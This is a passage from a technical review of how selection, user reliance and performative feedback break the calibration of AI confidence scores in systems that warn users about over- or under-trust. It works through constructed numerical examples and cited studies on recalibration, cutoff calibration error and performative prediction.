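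In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with actual accuracy (0.48). When only the human or only the AI was right, comparing the two estimates identified which was right 76% of the time, against 67% for a fixed threshold of 0.7 on the AI's confidence.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
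|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer and both estimates | 75.8% |
| AI's answer only after their own, if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden, if they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing a calibrated confidence score did not help. The three methods that compared the human with the AI did better, but only the one that asked for the participant's answer first was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence.

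Ma and colleagues made sure that the AI's scores were calibrated. The AI was a logistic regression trained on data from about 34,000 people, so the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues found in such models should be tiny. Ma and colleagues also selected the test cases so that the AI's accuracy matched its confidence. Of the 20 cases in the assisted round, ten had an average confidence of 0.6, and the AI was right on six of them. The other ten averaged 0.8, and it was right on eight. The experiment therefore shows the value of comparing human and AI when the AI's scores are calibrated, but it didn't test the method with an overconfident network.

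*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality of a network's confidence score. In the first round, eight people worked with two image classifiers, both 80% accurate. One used its softmax score, and the other used a score from a second network trained to predict whether the classifier's answer was right. Each classifier asked for help when its score fell below a threshold. The threshold started at 50%, fell by 5 points when the user ignored a request, and rose by 5 points when the user stepped in unasked.

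People left 2.37 wrong answers per 50 images uncorrected with the learned score, and 4.75 with the softmax score. The learned score also did better in a second round, with eight more people and a different trigger. The sample is small, and all the participants were engineers and scientists with experience of AI. The learned score separated right answers from wrong ones much more clearly, so better ranking may explain the gain. Without a comparison with temperature scaling, we cannot tell how much calibration contributed.

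The chatbot testbed in *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) has no confidence score for each answer. Its estimate of the AI's trustworthiness starts at 0.925, the language model's score on the MMLU exam questions. A hidden observer then raises or lowers the estimate as the chatbot does well or badly. The system calculates the user's trust level from questionnaires, ratings and accepted answers, and acts when that trust level differs from the estimate by more than a threshold.

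The benchmark score distorted the comparison. The 15 participants began with an average trust of 0.658, so the system classified all of them as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered any questions. Its standard message for under-trust is that the system performs well in general and users can rely on it. A high score on general exam questions is weak support for that advice in a legal dispute.

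Ding and colleagues also tried to make the system more sensitive where mistakes are more serious, by setting a lower threshold for riskier tasks. It did not work as they intended:

| Task | Threshold | Share of steps that would trigger action | Share with a threshold of 0.06 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.06 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Financial | 0.07 | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| Hiring | 0.08 | 69.4% | 79.6% |

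The legal task had the strictest threshold but the fewest warnings, because the gaps between the two estimates were smaller there. Fewer warnings would be right if the legal users' trust really was better justified. But the formulas for both estimates use hand-picked numbers, so a gap of 0.06 has no fixed meaning in terms of errors. Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting estimate should come from evidence about the kind of task, and that the system should otherwise make no judgement until it has enough evidence. For a classifier, this evidence could be its accuracy on held-out examples of the same task.

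## Does calibration hold for the cases that trigger a warning?

Engineers calibrate a confidence score on all their held-out cases, but a warning system acts on only some cases. A low-score alarm acts on those below its threshold, and a warning against over-trust acts on those where the user has chosen to rely on the AI. Even if 70% of all predictions scored 0.70 are correct, the share correct among those that trigger a warning could be 60% or 85%.

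### What selection does to a calibrated score

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive a formula for this difference. Take all the cases with the same score, and let q be the share that the classifier gets right and π the share that some rule selects. The accuracy among the selected cases is then

P(correct and selected) / π.

Code correctness and selection as 1 or 0. Their covariance is, by definition, P(correct and selected) − qπ, so

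accuracy among selected cases = q + covariance / π.

For a calibrated score, q equals the score, and the error that selection adds is the covariance divided by the selection rate. A little algebra gives the same error in a form that is easier to picture:

(1 − π) × (accuracy of the selected cases − accuracy of the others).

Calibration can be much worse among the flagged cases than overall when the warning rule picks out a few unusual cases, but only slightly worse when it flags nearly every case.

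Calibration holds if the covariance is zero at every score, meaning that the selected cases are right as often as other cases with the same score. A threshold on the score alone meets this condition. With the three-level classifier from the discussion of ranking, an alarm set at 0.90 flags all 800 predictions scored 0.80, so 80% of the flagged predictions at that score are right. Flagging a random half of them would give the same accuracy on average.

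A rule that uses other information can also be harmless, provided the score reflects what that information reveals about correctness. Somani and colleagues prove this for a score that equals the true probability given the whole input, when the selection rule uses only that input. Calibration is a much weaker property. For example, a constant score can be calibrated, but if a rule selects blurred images, their error rate will be higher than the constant implies.

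Improving an alarm can therefore make the confidence score it displays less accurate. For example, an alarm could also flag the error-prone images that Bennette and colleagues identified, whose predicted class changes after unusually little alteration. It would catch more errors, but the "confidence 0.95" a physician reads in the warning would be too high for the flagged cases.

### Reliance as a selection rule

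Users deciding whether to rely on the AI have information that its confidence score doesn't reflect. A physician sees the patient as well as the photograph, and may reject a diagnosis that is obviously wrong. The diagnoses the physician accepts are then more accurate than their scores indicate. They are less accurate than their scores if the AI's mistakes are persuasive. For example, the network may misclassify a melanoma that resembles a mole, and the physician may accept the wrong diagnosis because of the same resemblance.

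In this constructed example, 1,000 cases have a score of 0.70, and the AI is right on 700 of them. Users rely on it in 700 cases and work alone in the other 300.

| How users choose | AI correct where users rely on it | AI correct in the other 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| They spot some of its errors | 580 of 700 (83%) | 120 (40%) |
| Their choices are unrelated to its errors | 490 of 700 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
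| Its errors persuade them | 440 of 700 (63%) | 260 (87%) |

In the first row, the covariance is 0.58 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.09. Dividing it by the selection rate of 0.70 gives 0.129, the difference between the true accuracy of 0.829 and the score of 0.70. In the last row, the covariance is −0.05 and the difference is −0.071.

These errors are large enough to make the system warn users when it shouldn't and fail to warn them when it should. Suppose the users in the first row are right 75% of the time when they work alone. The system compares 0.75 with the score of 0.70 and shows a cue, although the AI is right 83% of the time on the cases they gave it. If they follow the cue every time, they get 525 of the 700 cases right instead of the 580 they would get by relying on the AI. In the last row, suppose users working alone are right 66% of the time. The system shows no cue, and if they rely on the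 AI, they get 440 cases right instead of the 462 they would get alone.

A cue against under-trust has the reverse problem. For users who spot errors, the AI is right in only 40% of the 300 cases they keep, but the score is still 0.70. A system that urged them to use the AI more in these cases would push them towards answers that are mostly wrong.

The user's own success rate must also be estimated on the cases they hand to the AI, because the trigger rule compares two probabilities and both have to describe those cases. People probably hand over the cases they find hard, so someone who is right on 75% of all cases might be right on 67% of the ones they hand over and 94% of the rest.

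The way cases are referred can affect calibration even before anyone makes a choice. If specialists see the more difficult referrals, images scored 0.80 might be classified correctly 75% of the time in their clinic and 85% of the time elsewhere. A specialist with a success rate of 0.78 would then get no warning, because the score is higher than 0.78, but would do better working alone.

The size of these effects for real users is unknown. The drone experiments used fixed success rates, and Ma and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to its confidence across all their test cases. That doesn't guarantee that the two matched on the cases where participants followed the AI. The best measurements come from systems in which software selects the cases.

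### Measurements from advertising

Somani and colleagues studied Microsoft's search advertising system. A model scores each advertisement's relevance to a search, filters remove some candidates, and an auction uses the scores to decide which of the rest to show. Labels come from a written standard of relevance, not from clicks, so the researchers could also measure calibration for advertisements that nobody saw.

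In the two regions tested, the model's scores had an ECE of 1.56% and 1.85% before filtering and 7.84% and 8.09% after, although the scores themselves had not changed. Among the highest-scored candidates, the share that was relevant was 6 to 24 percentage points lower than the score. The filters had kept advertisements that were less relevant than others with the same score, so this system behaved like users who are misled by persuasive errors.

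To find the cause, the researchers split the average error after filtering into three parts: the error that was already there, the effect of changes in how many cases fall into each score bin, and the change in accuracy inside the bins, which is the covariance term. The second part matters only if some bins were miscalibrated to begin with. In the first region, scores after filtering were too high by 7.3 points on average. The change in accuracy inside the bins contributed 7.5 points, which the other two parts together offset slightly. In the second region, the change in accuracy accounted for 7.0 of 7.8 points. Recalibrating the model's output more carefully could hardly have helped, because the model was already nearly calibrated on the cases it scored.

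A simulation on public data tested when a model stays calibrated on a selected subset of cases. The researchers trained one model to predict clicks and a second to predict another outcome, such as a purchase, then used the second to select about a tenth of the cases. Selecting cases without the second model did not change the average error. When both models had the same input features, selecting with the second model shifted the average error by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, because the click model's scores only approximated the true probabilities.

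When the second model also had features that the click model lacked, the results depended on the dataset. On Criteo advertising data, selecting the top tenth shifted the error by 6.8 points in one direction, and favouring the bottom tenth shifted it by 7.7 points in the other. On short-video recommendations, the shifts stayed below 1 point. Extra information breaks calibration only to the extent that it helps predict correctness beyond what the score already predicts, which is hard to guess in advance.

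### Choosing the best of many answers

When a system keeps only the highest-scoring of several answers, whether an answer is kept depends on the other answers' scores as well as its own. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that answers kept this way can be less accurate than individual answers with similar scores. Its StartLux language models assign probabilities to a fixed list of options and can be used to judge whether another model's answer to a problem is correct. Among individual answers that the 9-billion-parameter version scored at 80 to 90% confidence, 92% were correct. When the system generated 32 answers to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one, only 78% of the kept answers in that range were correct.

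The other 31 scores explain the drop. On an easy problem, several of the 32 answers will probably score above 0.90, so a top score of 0.85 suggests that the problem is hard. As a constructed example, suppose half of all problems are easy and scores near 0.85 are equally common on easy and hard problems. Suppose also that answers scored 0.85 are right 95% of the time on easy problems and 75% on hard ones. These average to 85%, so the score is calibrated for individual answers. Each other answer has a 0.5 probability of scoring below 0.85 on an easy problem and a 0.9 probability on a hard one.

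With four answers per problem, the chance that the other three all score below an answer at 0.85 is 0.5³ = 0.125 on an easy problem and 0.9³ = 0.729 on a hard one. A top-scoring answer at 0.85 therefore comes from a hard problem 85% of the time and is right 78% of the time.

The data fit this explanation. Zhuang and colleagues grouped the answers with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 by the average score of the competing answers. Accuracy was 75.6% where that average was low, 93.4% where it was in the middle and 98.3% where it was high.

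After ordinary recalibration on individual answers, the kept answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and judging model when there were 16 answers to choose from. The gap grew with the number of answers in all 126 runs. When confidence thresholds were set on individual answers to keep errors among accepted answers below 5%, the error rate exceeded that limit in 44 of 67 combinations once the system kept the best of 16. It did not exceed the limit in any combination when the thresholds were set on the kept answers.

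Some StartLux models can also reason before answering. If the first confidence score is too low, the model reasons at length and gives a second one, which is closer to how a warning system works. Of the 12 models tested, 11 were less accurate on questions that had gone through this step than on other questions with the same final confidence. The first score contained information about difficulty that the final score did not. On tasks that need a lot of reasoning, the effect could reverse, because initial confidence was low on the questions where reasoning helped most.

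An overall guarantee can hide a group with a high error rate. On a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, a threshold was meant to limit errors to 5%, but nearly 28% of the answers it accepted from the reasoning step were wrong. Only a tenth of the questions had gone through that step, so they had little effect on the average.

The advertising system and StartLux show that selection can turn good calibration into errors of 7 points or more. But neither involves a person deciding whether to trust an AI, so we can't use them to predict how much, or in which direction, physicians or other users would shift the accuracy.

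### Refitting on the selected cases

The direct fix is to fit the recalibration map on cases that have passed the same selection. Somani and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression on about 500,000 labelled candidates that had passed filtering in an earlier week. They then tested it for 20 days on 5% of searches, randomly split between the original and refitted scores.

| Stage | Region 1, original | Region 1, refitted | Region 2, original | Region 2, refitted |
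|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the auction | 7.84% | 3.14% | 8.09% | 2.34% |
| Advertisements shown | 6.33% | 2.33% | 7.11% | 1.43% |

Refitting removed 60 to 80% of the expected calibration error (ECE) and also improved the system's decisions. The system showed 3.1% fewer advertisements in one region and 9.2% fewer in the other, people clicked on them slightly more often, and revenue did not change significantly. Even after refitting, the ECE before the auction was higher than that of the model's original output.

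For warnings against over-trust, engineers would record which held-out cases users hand to the AI and fit the recalibration map on those. In the constructed example, this would replace the score of 0.70 with 0.83 for users who spot errors and 0.63 for users who are persuaded by them. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of user would give 0.73, which is wrong for both. The engineers would therefore have to fit separate maps for different kinds of user or give the map information about the user as an input.

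Zhuang and colleagues take the second approach for software. Their map uses both the confidence and the information used for the selection, such as the number of competing answers and their average score. They prove that if a score is calibrated for every combination of score and such information, it stays calibrated under any selection based on the two. In 184 tests, the gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from 11.7 points of underconfidence to 20.5 points of overconfidence without the new maps, and from 2.7 points of underconfidence to 2.1 points of overconfidence with them. On datasets unlike those used for fitting, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained, so distribution shift can still make the recalibrated scores overconfident.

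The same problem arises with prediction sets, which list possible answers and are supposed to contain the true one with a chosen probability. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug candidates in which the sets were supposed to miss the true answer 1% of the time. Among the sets that looked promising because they contained only the answer "active", more than 30% missed it. The paper corrects this by calibrating only on the held-out cases that the same rule would have selected in place of the new case. The guarantee is exact even with finite data, but the method requires applying the selection rule to old cases. A software filter can be rerun on those cases, but a physician's decision to trust the AI is available only if somebody recorded it.

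### Calibrating within levels of the user's confidence

A user's own confidence is the easiest piece of their private information to record. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that ignoring it can make a calibrated score impossible to use well. They study decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The user forms an initial confidence that treatment would help, sees the AI's confidence, and then decides. In their definition, a user is rational if greater confidence, from either the user or the AI, never makes treatment less likely.

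They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which no rational way of deciding is optimal, even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence rises with the true chance of benefit. The table gives a constructed example, showing how many of the 100 patients in each cell would benefit from treatment. Treating is the right decision only for those who would benefit.

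| | AI confidence 0.4 | AI confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's confidence low | 10 | 80 |
| Physician's confidence high | 70 | 40 |

The AI is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients in the first column benefit and 120 of the 200 in the second. The physician's confidence is also informative, since 90 of 200 patients benefit when it is low and 110 of 200 when it is high. But when both are confident, only 40% benefit, perhaps because the same misleading symptom raises the confidence of both.

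The best policy treats the patients in the cells with 80 and 70 and gets 300 of the 400 decisions right. A rational physician can't follow it, because it means treating a patient when the AI's confidence is 0.4 and not treating a similar patient when it is 0.6. The best rational policy treats everyone except the patients for whom both confidences are low, and gets 280 right.

A more accurate AI would not necessarily solve this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the problem can arise even if the AI's confidence is the true probability given all its inputs, because the physician also has information that the AI lacks, and the AI's confidence is an average over what that information could be.

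They propose calibrating the AI's confidence separately within each level of the user's confidence. In the example, physicians with low initial confidence would see 0.1 and 0.8 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, and those with high confidence would see 0.7 and 0.4. It is then optimal to treat whenever the AI's confidence exceeds 0.5. The scores only need to be aligned, meaning the true chance of benefit never falls when each confidence stays the same or rises. If they are slightly misaligned, there is a rational policy whose loss is at most proportional to the misalignment.

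The same remedy would at least partly protect warnings about over-trust. If users' reliance on the AI depends only on its score and their own confidence, and the score is calibrated at each level of that confidence, the result of Zhuang and colleagues implies that the score stays calibrated on the cases where users rely on the AI. This no longer holds if reliance also depends on something unrecorded, such as how convincing the AI's explanation sounds. The system must also ask for the user's confidence before showing the AI's, which takes time on every case.

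It also needs more data. Five levels of user confidence and ten score bins make 50 groups. Getting 100 labelled cases in each group takes 5,000 cases if they are evenly spread, and more if they are not. Each case also needs a confidence level from a user.

### How much the remedy helps people

In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed about 15,000 predictions by 471 people who had seen an AI's advice. The four tasks were dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. The AI's confidence aligned best with the participants' own on the city task, which was also the only task where people with advice did better than the AI alone, measured by how well their confidence separated the two outcomes. Since the tasks differ in many other ways, this is weak evidence that alignment helps, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting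 it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a stronger test in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In an online game, 703 participants saw 21 of the 65 cards in a pile, guessed whether a card drawn from it was red or black, and could change their guess after seeing the AI's confidence. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. The worst-aligned group tended to see too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence indicated, and too many when it was less red.

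When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third. Calibration was the same in all three groups, so it could not explain the difference. But the groups had also seen different cards, so better information may explain some of the gain.

The fourth group avoids this problem. Its members saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI separately for each level of user confidence, using data from another 302 participants. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Participants made the best guess about 2 points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad, but the evidence was strong only for those who had started with the best guess. Recalibration therefore helped slightly in this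 experiment, and more data or finer bins might increase the benefit.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that with perfect alignment, the best policy is a single threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of the user's confidence. With 4 levels of user confidence and 10 of AI confidence, a learner has to learn 4 thresholds instead of 40 separate decisions. Without alignment, the utility lost while learning over T decisions can grow with the square root of (user levels × AI levels × T). With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps the loss to roughly the square root of (user levels × T × log T), regardless of the number of AI levels.

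The researchers ran such algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't on every task except the census task, even though the alignment was imperfect. In the census task, the true frequency often failed to rise with the AI's confidence. People may learn differently from these algorithms. The proofs also assume that the right answer becomes known after every decision, which is often false in medicine, where nobody learns whether an untreated patient would have benefited from treatment.

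### Withholding unreliable scores

A system can also leave the scores unchanged and use only the trustworthy ones. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) trains a second, small network to decide which cases to accept, aiming for calibrated scores among the accepted cases. This network rejects cases in which the score may be wrong, whereas an ordinary selector rejects cases in which the prediction may be wrong. It can therefore accept a case with a score of 0.60 if about 60% of such predictions are correct.

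Suppose a classifier is calibrated on images from one camera but 10 points overconfident on images from another. Accepting only images from the first camera removes the calibration error, although it may not remove the hardest images. Real inputs are rarely labeled this clearly, so the selector uses the classifier's probabilities and several measures of how unusual the input is. Fisch and colleagues trained the selector on deliberately altered data so that it would work under distribution shift.

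Across different rates of rejection, the new selector lowered calibration error on the accepted cases by 18 to 25% compared with common alternatives such as rejecting the least confident predictions. The tests used corrupted photographs and chest scans from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. The task on the scans was to predict lung cancer within six years. Rejecting by confidence kept mainly the patients at very low risk and excluded a disproportionate share of those who did develop cancer. The new selector did this less, so more of the patients who most needed a risk estimate received a usable one.

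In a warning system, such a selector could suppress the comparison between human and AI whenever the score is doubtful. This alone would not solve the problem of reliance, because users would still choose which of the accepted cases to hand to the AI. If those choices were related to the AI's errors, they could break the calibration again. The selector would have to be trained on cases that users had handed to the AI.

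### How little data lies near the threshold

Calibration can fail among the warned cases even when the alarm triggers only on low scores. Such a rule preserves perfect calibration, but real scores are only roughly calibrated, and the warned cases are too few to measure their accuracy precisely. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 held-out cases fall below the threshold and the classifier gets 60% of them right. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 78%.

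Miscalibration in such a small group has little effect on the overall ECE. If the 30 cases, 3% of the total, have an average score of 0.80 and a true accuracy of 0.60, they are overconfident by 20 points but add only 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006 to the ECE. A classifier could therefore have an excellent ECE of 0.6% and still be badly overconfident on the cases that trigger a warning.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure designed for decisions with thresholds. For each interval of scores, it takes the average of (outcome − score) over all cases, counting cases outside the interval as zero. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value that any interval gives. If this error is δ, the average gap among the cases in an interval is at most

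δ / (share of cases in the interval).

With δ = 0.006 and a share of 0.03, the limit is 0.20, the same as the gap in the example. By the same formula, engineers need a cutoff error of no more than 0.0015 to be sure that the gap among the rarest 3% of cases is at most 5 points.

A small cutoff error also limits the loss from a bad threshold decision. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, if the losses from the two kinds of mistake are scaled to add up to 1, no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can lower the average loss by more than twice the cutoff error. ECE gives a stronger guarantee that covers any recalibration, but nobody can verify it from data when the scores vary continuously. The cutoff error can be estimated for any classifier, and the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

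The proven limits on the estimate's error are still too loose for ordinary test sets. With 95% probability, the estimate from n cases is within about 22.4/√n of the true value. That margin is 0.71 for 1,000 cases and shrinks to 0.01 only at about 5 million. The bound is not enough to certify a clinic's alarm, although it covers the worst case and actual errors should be much smaller.

Isotonic regression has a guaranteed limit on its cutoff error, and the limit shrinks as the held-out set grows. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, and Rossellini and colleagues construct a case in which it stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data because no logistic curve fits. In CalArena, smooth methods such as Platt scaling usually lowered the Brier score more than isotonic regression did, so the guarantee is not a reason to abandon them on small datasets. An engineer with thousands of cases near the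 threshold has good reason to try both.

Reducing the standard error from 0.09 to 0.03 takes about 270 warned cases. If 3% of images trigger a warning, that means about 9,000 held-out images. The classifier can score all 9,000 without labels, so experts need to label only the 270 below the threshold. For a warning against over-trust, the engineers would also have to show those images to users and record when they rely on the AI. If users relied on it 70% of the time, reaching 270 usable cases would take about 390 images below the threshold, or about 13,000 in all.

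## Does calibration hold once users respond to the warnings?

Fitting a score on the cases that trigger a warning works only if those cases stay the same once the warnings begin. But people may respond to the warnings by submitting different cases, checking some cases more than others, or acting in ways that change the outcome the AI predicted.

### Three ways in which warnings change the data

A physician who gets a warning may retake the photograph in the hope of a better score, much as a chatbot user rephrases a question. In a constructed example, half of 1,000 lesions are easy and half are hard. Photographs of easy lesions score above 0.90, and so get no warning, 90% of the time, and the classifier is right on 98% of those. Photographs of hard lesions score above 0.90 only 30% of the time, and the classifier is right on 70% of those. With one photograph each, 600 lesions get no warning,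 and 91% of their diagnoses are right. If physicians retake every photograph that gets a warning once, the number of lesions without a warning rises to 750, but only 88% of their diagnoses are right, because most of the lesions added by the retakes are hard.

Sending different cases can therefore change how often a prediction with a given score is correct. This rate stays the same only if the score already reflects every relevant difference between the new and old cases. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in their review of this field, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. Their example is a hospital triage system that changes which patients arrive and when, but not how symptoms relate to diseases.

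Checking mainly the warned cases distorts the accuracy that engineers measure, although the true accuracy at each score stays the same. A bank has the same problem when it learns about repayment only from the loans it approved. The three-level classifier made 9,000 predictions with a score of 0.98, and 180 were wrong. Suppose physicians biopsy every warned lesion and 300 unwarned ones that look suspicious, and find 60 of the 180 errors. Among the biopsied lesions with a score of 0.98, the classifier is right 80% of the time, although it is right 98% of the time across all 9,000 predictions. If the engineers refit on these biopsies, they replace 0.98 with 0.80, and the system then warns about all 9,000 predictions. The bias can also run the other way if the clinic records every unwarned diagnosis as correct, because the classifier then appears to be right 100% of the time.

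When users act on a prediction about the future, they can change the outcome. For example, a warning that a patient is likely to return to hospital can lead to follow-up care that prevents the return. Suppose 100 patients have a calibrated risk of 0.30, and follow-up care prevents a third of the returns. Then 20 patients return instead of 30, and the predicted risk is 10 percentage points too high. Fybish and Susnjak call this concept shift, because the relation between a patient's features and the outcome has changed. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts death. The skin classifier does not have this problem, because a warning cannot change whether a lesion is a melanoma.

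A loss of calibration can therefore mean that the warnings are working. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple case in which doctors used to treat two groups of patients alike and now treat them differently according to a model's score. A model that was calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if it made no difference to outcomes in either group, because the treatment did not change or the change had no effect.

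Miscalibration does not prove that a model is useful, however, since harm also changes outcomes. Nor does good ranking prove it. In one hypothetical example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited lose the treatment. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and it separates the two groups even better than before. The mathematics and simulations show that this can happen under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does.

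### Performative prediction and stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models whose use changes the data on which they are evaluated. A model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), the data that result from using the model with parameters θ.

A model is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that result from using the first model. Retraining on those data gives back the same model. A stable model is not necessarily optimal, because another model might produce different data and have a lower loss on them.

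One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θx. With both of the example's constants set to 0.2, the true probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. The table shows the results for x = 1.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance once in use | Average squared error |
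|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before use | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The first model stopped being calibrated once people began to use it. Retraining moves its forecast from 0.70 to 0.74, then to 0.748, and then towards 0.75, where it is calibrated for the outcomes it produces. But the model with the lowest loss is overconfident by nearly 7 points. Its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the miscalibration raises it. When forecasts can influence outcomes, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that calibrated probabilities get the lowest loss.

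Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere) and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under related conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can otherwise be far apart.

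Because a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Refitting only a temperature T comes closer to meeting the original conditions, because log loss is convex in 1/T. The condition that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data is a bigger problem for warnings, since lowering a score from 0.91 to 0.89 can trigger a warning and change what the user does.

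Liley, Emerson and colleagues (*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, 2020) study repeated refitting of a model when higher risk scores lead to more preventive help. They prove that successive scores can settle at one value or end up alternating between two, depending on how strongly the help responds to the score. In a constructed example, a group of patients has a 0.60 risk of returning to hospital without help. One hospital gives help in proportion to the score, which lowers the risk by half the score. Another helps only patients with scores above 0.50, which lowers their risk to 0.20.

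| Score | Help in proportion to the score | Help only above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After 1 refit | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After 2 refits | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| After 3 refits | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| Eventually | 0.40 | Alternates between 0.60 and 0.20 |

The theorem assumes a smooth response, but a threshold acts like an extremely steep one. Patients at the second hospital get help in one period and none in the next, although their underlying risk never changes.

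Even the stable score of 0.40 is easy to misread, because it is correct only while the hospital keeps giving the help that the score prompts. If a manager decides that patients with a risk of 0.40 need no help, their risk rises back to 0.60. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination, which can lower the measured risk so far that, judging by a later model, nobody seems to need the vaccine.

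### When recalibration never settles

Recalibration can also cycle when users change no outcomes, if the new scores change which cases the engineers see. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) shows this with search advertising. Its system displays an ad if the advertiser's bid per click times the predicted chance of a click is at least 1.

Suppose two advertisements have the same raw prediction, so any recalibration gives them the same new one. The first has a click rate of 70% and a bid of 4, and the second has a click rate of 10% and a bid of 2. If the shared prediction is 0.70, the system shows both, and the average click rate is 40%. The engineers therefore lower the prediction to 0.40. The system then shows only the first advertisement, so the click rate rises to 70% and the engineers raise the prediction back to 0.70. This cycle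 never ends, and more data would not help, because the example already assumes that the click rates are measured exactly.

The best prediction for this system is miscalibrated. Showing an advertisement costs 1, so the first earns 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 1.8 on average and the second loses 0.8. Any prediction from 0.25 up to just below 0.50 shows only the first, but all of these predictions are below its true click rate of 70%. In another example, with four advertisements, several predictions are calibrated for the advertisements they select but differ in value. A calibrated score therefore does not prove that the system makes good selections.

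A warning against over-trust could cycle in the same way. In this constructed example, 100 cases have the same raw score. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 routine cases and 50% of the 50 unusual ones, while users working alone are right on 75% of both kinds. Calibrated on all 100 cases, the score is 0.70, so the system shows a warning whenever a user chooses the AI. Users respond by deciding the unusual cases themselves. The engineers then refit on the cases that users still leave to the AI, and the score rises to 0.90. The warning disappears, users leave every case to the AI again, and the next refit brings the score back to 0.70. About 82 of the 100 cases are decided correctly with the warning and 70 without it, so every other refit removes a useful warning.

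The engineers can break this cycle by recording the user's choice before the cue appears and fitting the score on all the cases the user first gave to the AI, including those the user later took back. The score then stays at 0.70 and the cue stays on. This works as long as users don't start choosing differently because they expect the cue.

McMahan and Muralidharan also prove that a calibrated and value-maximising map exists if the bids and search queries contain no information about click rates beyond the raw prediction. A score stays calibrated after selection under a similar condition.

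### Controlling the error rate instead

If users' responses keep changing the score, engineers can try to limit the harm directly. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjust a decision threshold to keep the average loss below a chosen limit, even though the threshold affects the data. They call this calibrating the model, but it does not make confidence match accuracy.

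For a clinic that wants to limit the share of all predictions that are wrong and carry no warning, the method would work like this:

1. Start with a threshold that causes no loss, by warning about every prediction.
2. Use the system at this threshold and label a random sample of cases.
3. For each lower threshold, calculate the loss it would have had on the sample. Add a margin for sampling error, then add τ times the distance from the current threshold.
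4. Move to the lowest threshold at which this total is within the limit.
5. Repeat until a move is smaller than a minimum step fixed in advance.

The τ term allows for changes in users' behaviour when the threshold moves. Suppose the limit on unwarned errors is 5%, the sampling margin is 1 point and τ is 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 1.00 to 0.94 adds 0.5 × 0.06, or 3 points, to the margin, so the clinic can do this only if at most 1% of the sample would be unwarned errors at 0.94. The next round then starts from 0.94, with data on how users behave at that threshold.

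With a probability chosen in advance, every threshold the method uses along the way keeps the true loss within the limit, and the final loss is no more than a chosen amount below that limit. The second condition prevents the method from staying within the limit by warning about everything forever.

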